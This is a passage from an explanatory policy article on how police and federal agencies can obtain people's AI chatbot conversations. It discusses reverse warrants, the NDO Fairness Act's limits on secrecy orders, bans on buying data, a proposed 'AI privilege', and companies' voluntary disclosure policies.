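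Police groups opposed early versions of CalECPA, but California officers still use electronic evidence, including evidence from geofence warrants. The law has restricted those warrants less than its supporters might have hoped. In *People v. Meza* (2023), a state appeals court found a geofence warrant too broad under the Fourth Amendment but upheld the convictions under the good-faith exception. The court also rejected the defendants' separate claim under CalECPA.

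CalECPA doesn't bind the FBI, and the Government Surveillance Reform Act would bind only federal agencies. The federal bill therefore wouldn't protect a user's chats from a county detective in a state without its own statute. It would, however, prevent federal agents from using records that state police obtained in a way forbidden to federal agencies.

States have passed many laws about chatbots, but most don't address government access to conversations. IAPP's *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* compares 12 that share a basic structure, with rules on telling users that they are talking to AI, responding to signs of self-harm and protecting minors. The Congressional Internet Caucus Academy's *Re-Drawing the Privacy Line* (2026), the transcript of a briefing for congressional staff, singles out Utah as a state that has clarified the rules for police. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute,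 a libertarian think tank, said at the briefing that differing state laws cause fewer problems in this area than in consumer privacy, because each state is restraining its own officers.

### Limits on reverse warrants

Even with a warrant requirement, police could seek a reverse warrant to search for everyone who typed a certain prompt. The Government Surveillance Reform Act would stop federal agents from using a subpoena to identify unknown customers in bulk, but it has no general ban on reverse warrants, so the Maine warrant for the Sherlock Holmes prompt would still be possible.

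Legislators in New York and California have proposed complete bans on reverse location and keyword searches, but the original bills, from 2020 and 2023, did not pass. Police can defend these searches by citing *Seymour*, where a keyword warrant helped them find suspects in a deadly arson after other leads had failed. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy & Technology argued at the congressional briefing that reverse searches invert the Fourth Amendment process, because police search sensitive data first and develop probable cause from what they find.

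Strict limits could address much of this objection without a complete ban. A statute could require evidence that the offender had typed a particular text, make the company report the number of matches before releasing any conversation, and require a judge's approval before the company named anyone. The Maine warrant would meet the first condition, since the suspect had told an agent what he typed, but a search for everyone who had asked about a poison would not.

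### Secrecy orders and notice to users

The NDO Fairness Act, named after non-disclosure orders, has advanced furthest. The House passed it by voice vote on August 31, 2026. It had approved earlier versions twice, according to Reform Government Surveillance's *RGS Applauds Third Passage of the NDO Fairness Act* (2026). The Senate received the bill, H.R. 6048, on September 14 and sent it to the Judiciary Committee, according to FastDemocracy's *NDO Fairness Act of 2025*. Senators Lee and Chris Coons have introduced a companion bill, S. 3663.

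The text in the Congressional Record (2026) would limit most secrecy orders to 90 days, or a year in child sexual exploitation cases. A judge would have to read the underlying demand and find in writing that telling the user would probably cause a specific harm, although written findings would not be required in child exploitation cases. Prosecutors could ask for extensions of up to 90 days. Once an order expired, the government would have five business days to send the user a copy of the demand, and the user could then ask for a copy of what the provider had disclosed. A provider that challenged an order would get at least a temporary pause, normally 72 hours, before having to hand over the data.

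Representative Scott Fitzgerald, the bill's sponsor, said Google received more than 24,000 subpoenas covering nearly 54,000 accounts in the second half of 2024, almost all with secrecy orders. He also cited orders that stopped phone companies from telling members of Congress that a special counsel had obtained their call records. Microsoft supports the bill.

Investigators can object that 90 days is too short for a long fraud or organized-crime case. Representative Jamie Raskin, who supports the bill, acknowledged that early notice can endanger an undercover agent or lead a suspect to destroy evidence. The bill addresses this by allowing extensions, though each one requires more paperwork and a new explanation.

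The bill amends the Stored Communications Act, so it might not help AI users if courts decide that the Act does not cover chatbots. It also provides for notice only to a "named customer or subscriber", which may exclude the 999 innocent people whose conversations match a reverse warrant. In such cases, CalECPA requires police to notify the state Department of Justice, which publishes the information. But journalists at The Markup found in 2021 that the state's database listed far fewer geofence warrants than Google had reported receiving from California.

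### Purchased data

The Government Surveillance Reform Act would generally ban federal law enforcement from buying personal data about Americans and people in the United States, and would place similar limits on intelligence agencies. The ban would cover conversations that a browser extension copied and a broker sold. But agencies could acquire a dataset that included protected data if they could not reasonably separate that data out and they followed rules to reduce it. Commercial datasets usually mix many people's records, so the strength of the ban would depend on how strictly agencies applied this exception.

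The House passed a separate ban, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, in April 2024, but the Senate never passed it. Davidson has also sought a ban through an amendment to a bill renewing Section 702. In 2025 Montana became the first state to bar its police from buying data that would otherwise require a warrant.

Huddleston and Laperruque each gave a reason to bar police from buying data that advertisers can buy. Huddleston said users of a weather app may be happy to share their location for a forecast without wanting the government to have it. Laperruque added that the government, unlike companies, can arrest people. He also urged Congress not to wait for a general consumer privacy law, which it has struggled for more than a decade to write.

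### Excluding evidence and counting requests

A statutory warrant rule is weaker if prosecutors can use evidence that officers obtained by breaking it. Pell and Salgado propose excluding such evidence, but prosecutors would object that a guilty defendant could then go free because an officer chose the wrong form. Congress could respond by limiting exclusion to serious violations or by including a good-faith exception. But a broad exception would leave many defendants with no remedy when officers break the rule.

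Public reporting would help people who never face trial. The NDO Fairness Act would require annual figures, by federal court district, on the people whose data the government sought, the secrecy orders judges granted or denied, and the resulting arrests and convictions. The Government Surveillance Reform Act would extend the courts' annual wiretap report to cover demands for stored communications.

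It would also let companies report national security demands in bands of 200, with exact figures above 1,000. This would reveal more about Google than about OpenAI, whose latest published range was already 0 to 249. National totals reveal little about any one investigation, though officials may worry that targets could learn from detailed figures which services to avoid. The most useful figures for AI users would be the number of reverse warrants and the number of accounts each one matched. EFF wants companies to voluntarily publish a count of bulk orders.

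### The proposed AI privilege

In June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the order to preserve deleted chats, Sam Altman suggested an "AI privilege" and said that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or doctor. He did not propose a detailed rule, and no American statute is known to have created such a privilege. It could cover every private conversation with a chatbot or only requests for medical or legal help.

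Unlike a warrant rule, a privilege for AI conversations would generally let a tenant keep her chats about her asthma out of evidence, and her landlord's lawyer could not demand them in a lawsuit over the rent. Existing privileges have exceptions, such as when a client uses a lawyer's advice to commit a crime, and an AI privilege would presumably need similar ones.

Supporters can argue that many people ask a chatbot because they cannot afford a professional, and that it seems unfair to keep a wealthy defendant's questions to a lawyer secret but not a poor defendant's questions to Claude. But a lawyer has professional duties and can lose their license for betraying a client. In *Heppner*, the court denied privilege partly because Claude is not a lawyer. The People-First Chatbot Act takes nearly the opposite approach to Altman's, since it would forbid providers from suggesting that a chatbot's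 answers are equivalent to a professional's.

In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a police officer's conversations with a licensed social worker, after the officer had shot a man, were privileged. It reasoned that therapy depends on trust, and that courts would lose little evidence because patients would often not say such things without the privilege. The second argument is weaker for chatbots, because hundreds of millions of people already confide in them without a privilege. The people who stay silent are harder to count, but a broad privilege would clearly remove evidence that courts can now obtain.

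A privilege for AI conversations could also protect the companies. If one had covered the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations and survived her death, OpenAI might have used it to withhold them from the victims' families. A narrower rule would avoid much of this by protecting a client's conversations with a chatbot only when a lawyer directs the client to use it, a possibility Judge Rakoff left open in *Heppner*.

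### Company promises and the case for acting first

Until Congress acts, users depend heavily on companies' voluntary promises. EFF asks AI companies to fight bulk orders in court, warn users before complying with a demand and publish regular reports. Companies can adopt such rules quickly, and technology companies insisted on warrants for email when no federal statute clearly required them.

An AI provider can withdraw its own policies in a day, and they do not bind its competitors. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that deceives its customers, but generally cannot stop it from announcing a weaker policy for the future. Government agencies can also weaken their own policies. The Justice Department's 2017 policy limited secrecy orders to one year in most cases. Raskin told the House in August 2026 that the limit was now three years and that the department could ignore it at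 will.

OpenAI's policy on civil lawsuits leaves the company much discretion. It promises to notify users before disclosure only "where legally possible and appropriate". It reserves the right to object when a lawyer has not first asked the other party for the data, or to reject a request that is too broad, but does not commit to doing either. A landlord's lawyer who asked OpenAI for a tenant's chats might get nothing, but the tenant could not make the company object. Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland have an additional procedural protection, because lawyers must serve requests for these users' data on OpenAI's Irish company.

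Laperruque argues that Congress should act before the courts do. Police obtained the *Chatrie* warrant in 2019, and he estimates that a final ruling on its validity could come 10 to 12 years later. Litigation over purchased data has barely begun, because agencies keep their purchases secret. He also points out that Congress has followed important rulings with detailed statutes, passing the Wiretap Act after *Katz* and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act after the Court rejected warrantless domestic security wiretaps in 1972. A new statute could require more of the government than the Fourth Amendment does, but not less.

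The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could instead leave the constitutional questions to the courts. One reason for caution about legislating is that statutes become outdated, as the 1986 Act's rules for payroll processors and 180-day-old email did. The Government Surveillance Reform Act reduces this risk by covering an instruction to "any service provided by an online service provider" and naming chatbots only as an example, so courts could apply the definition to whatever replaces them.
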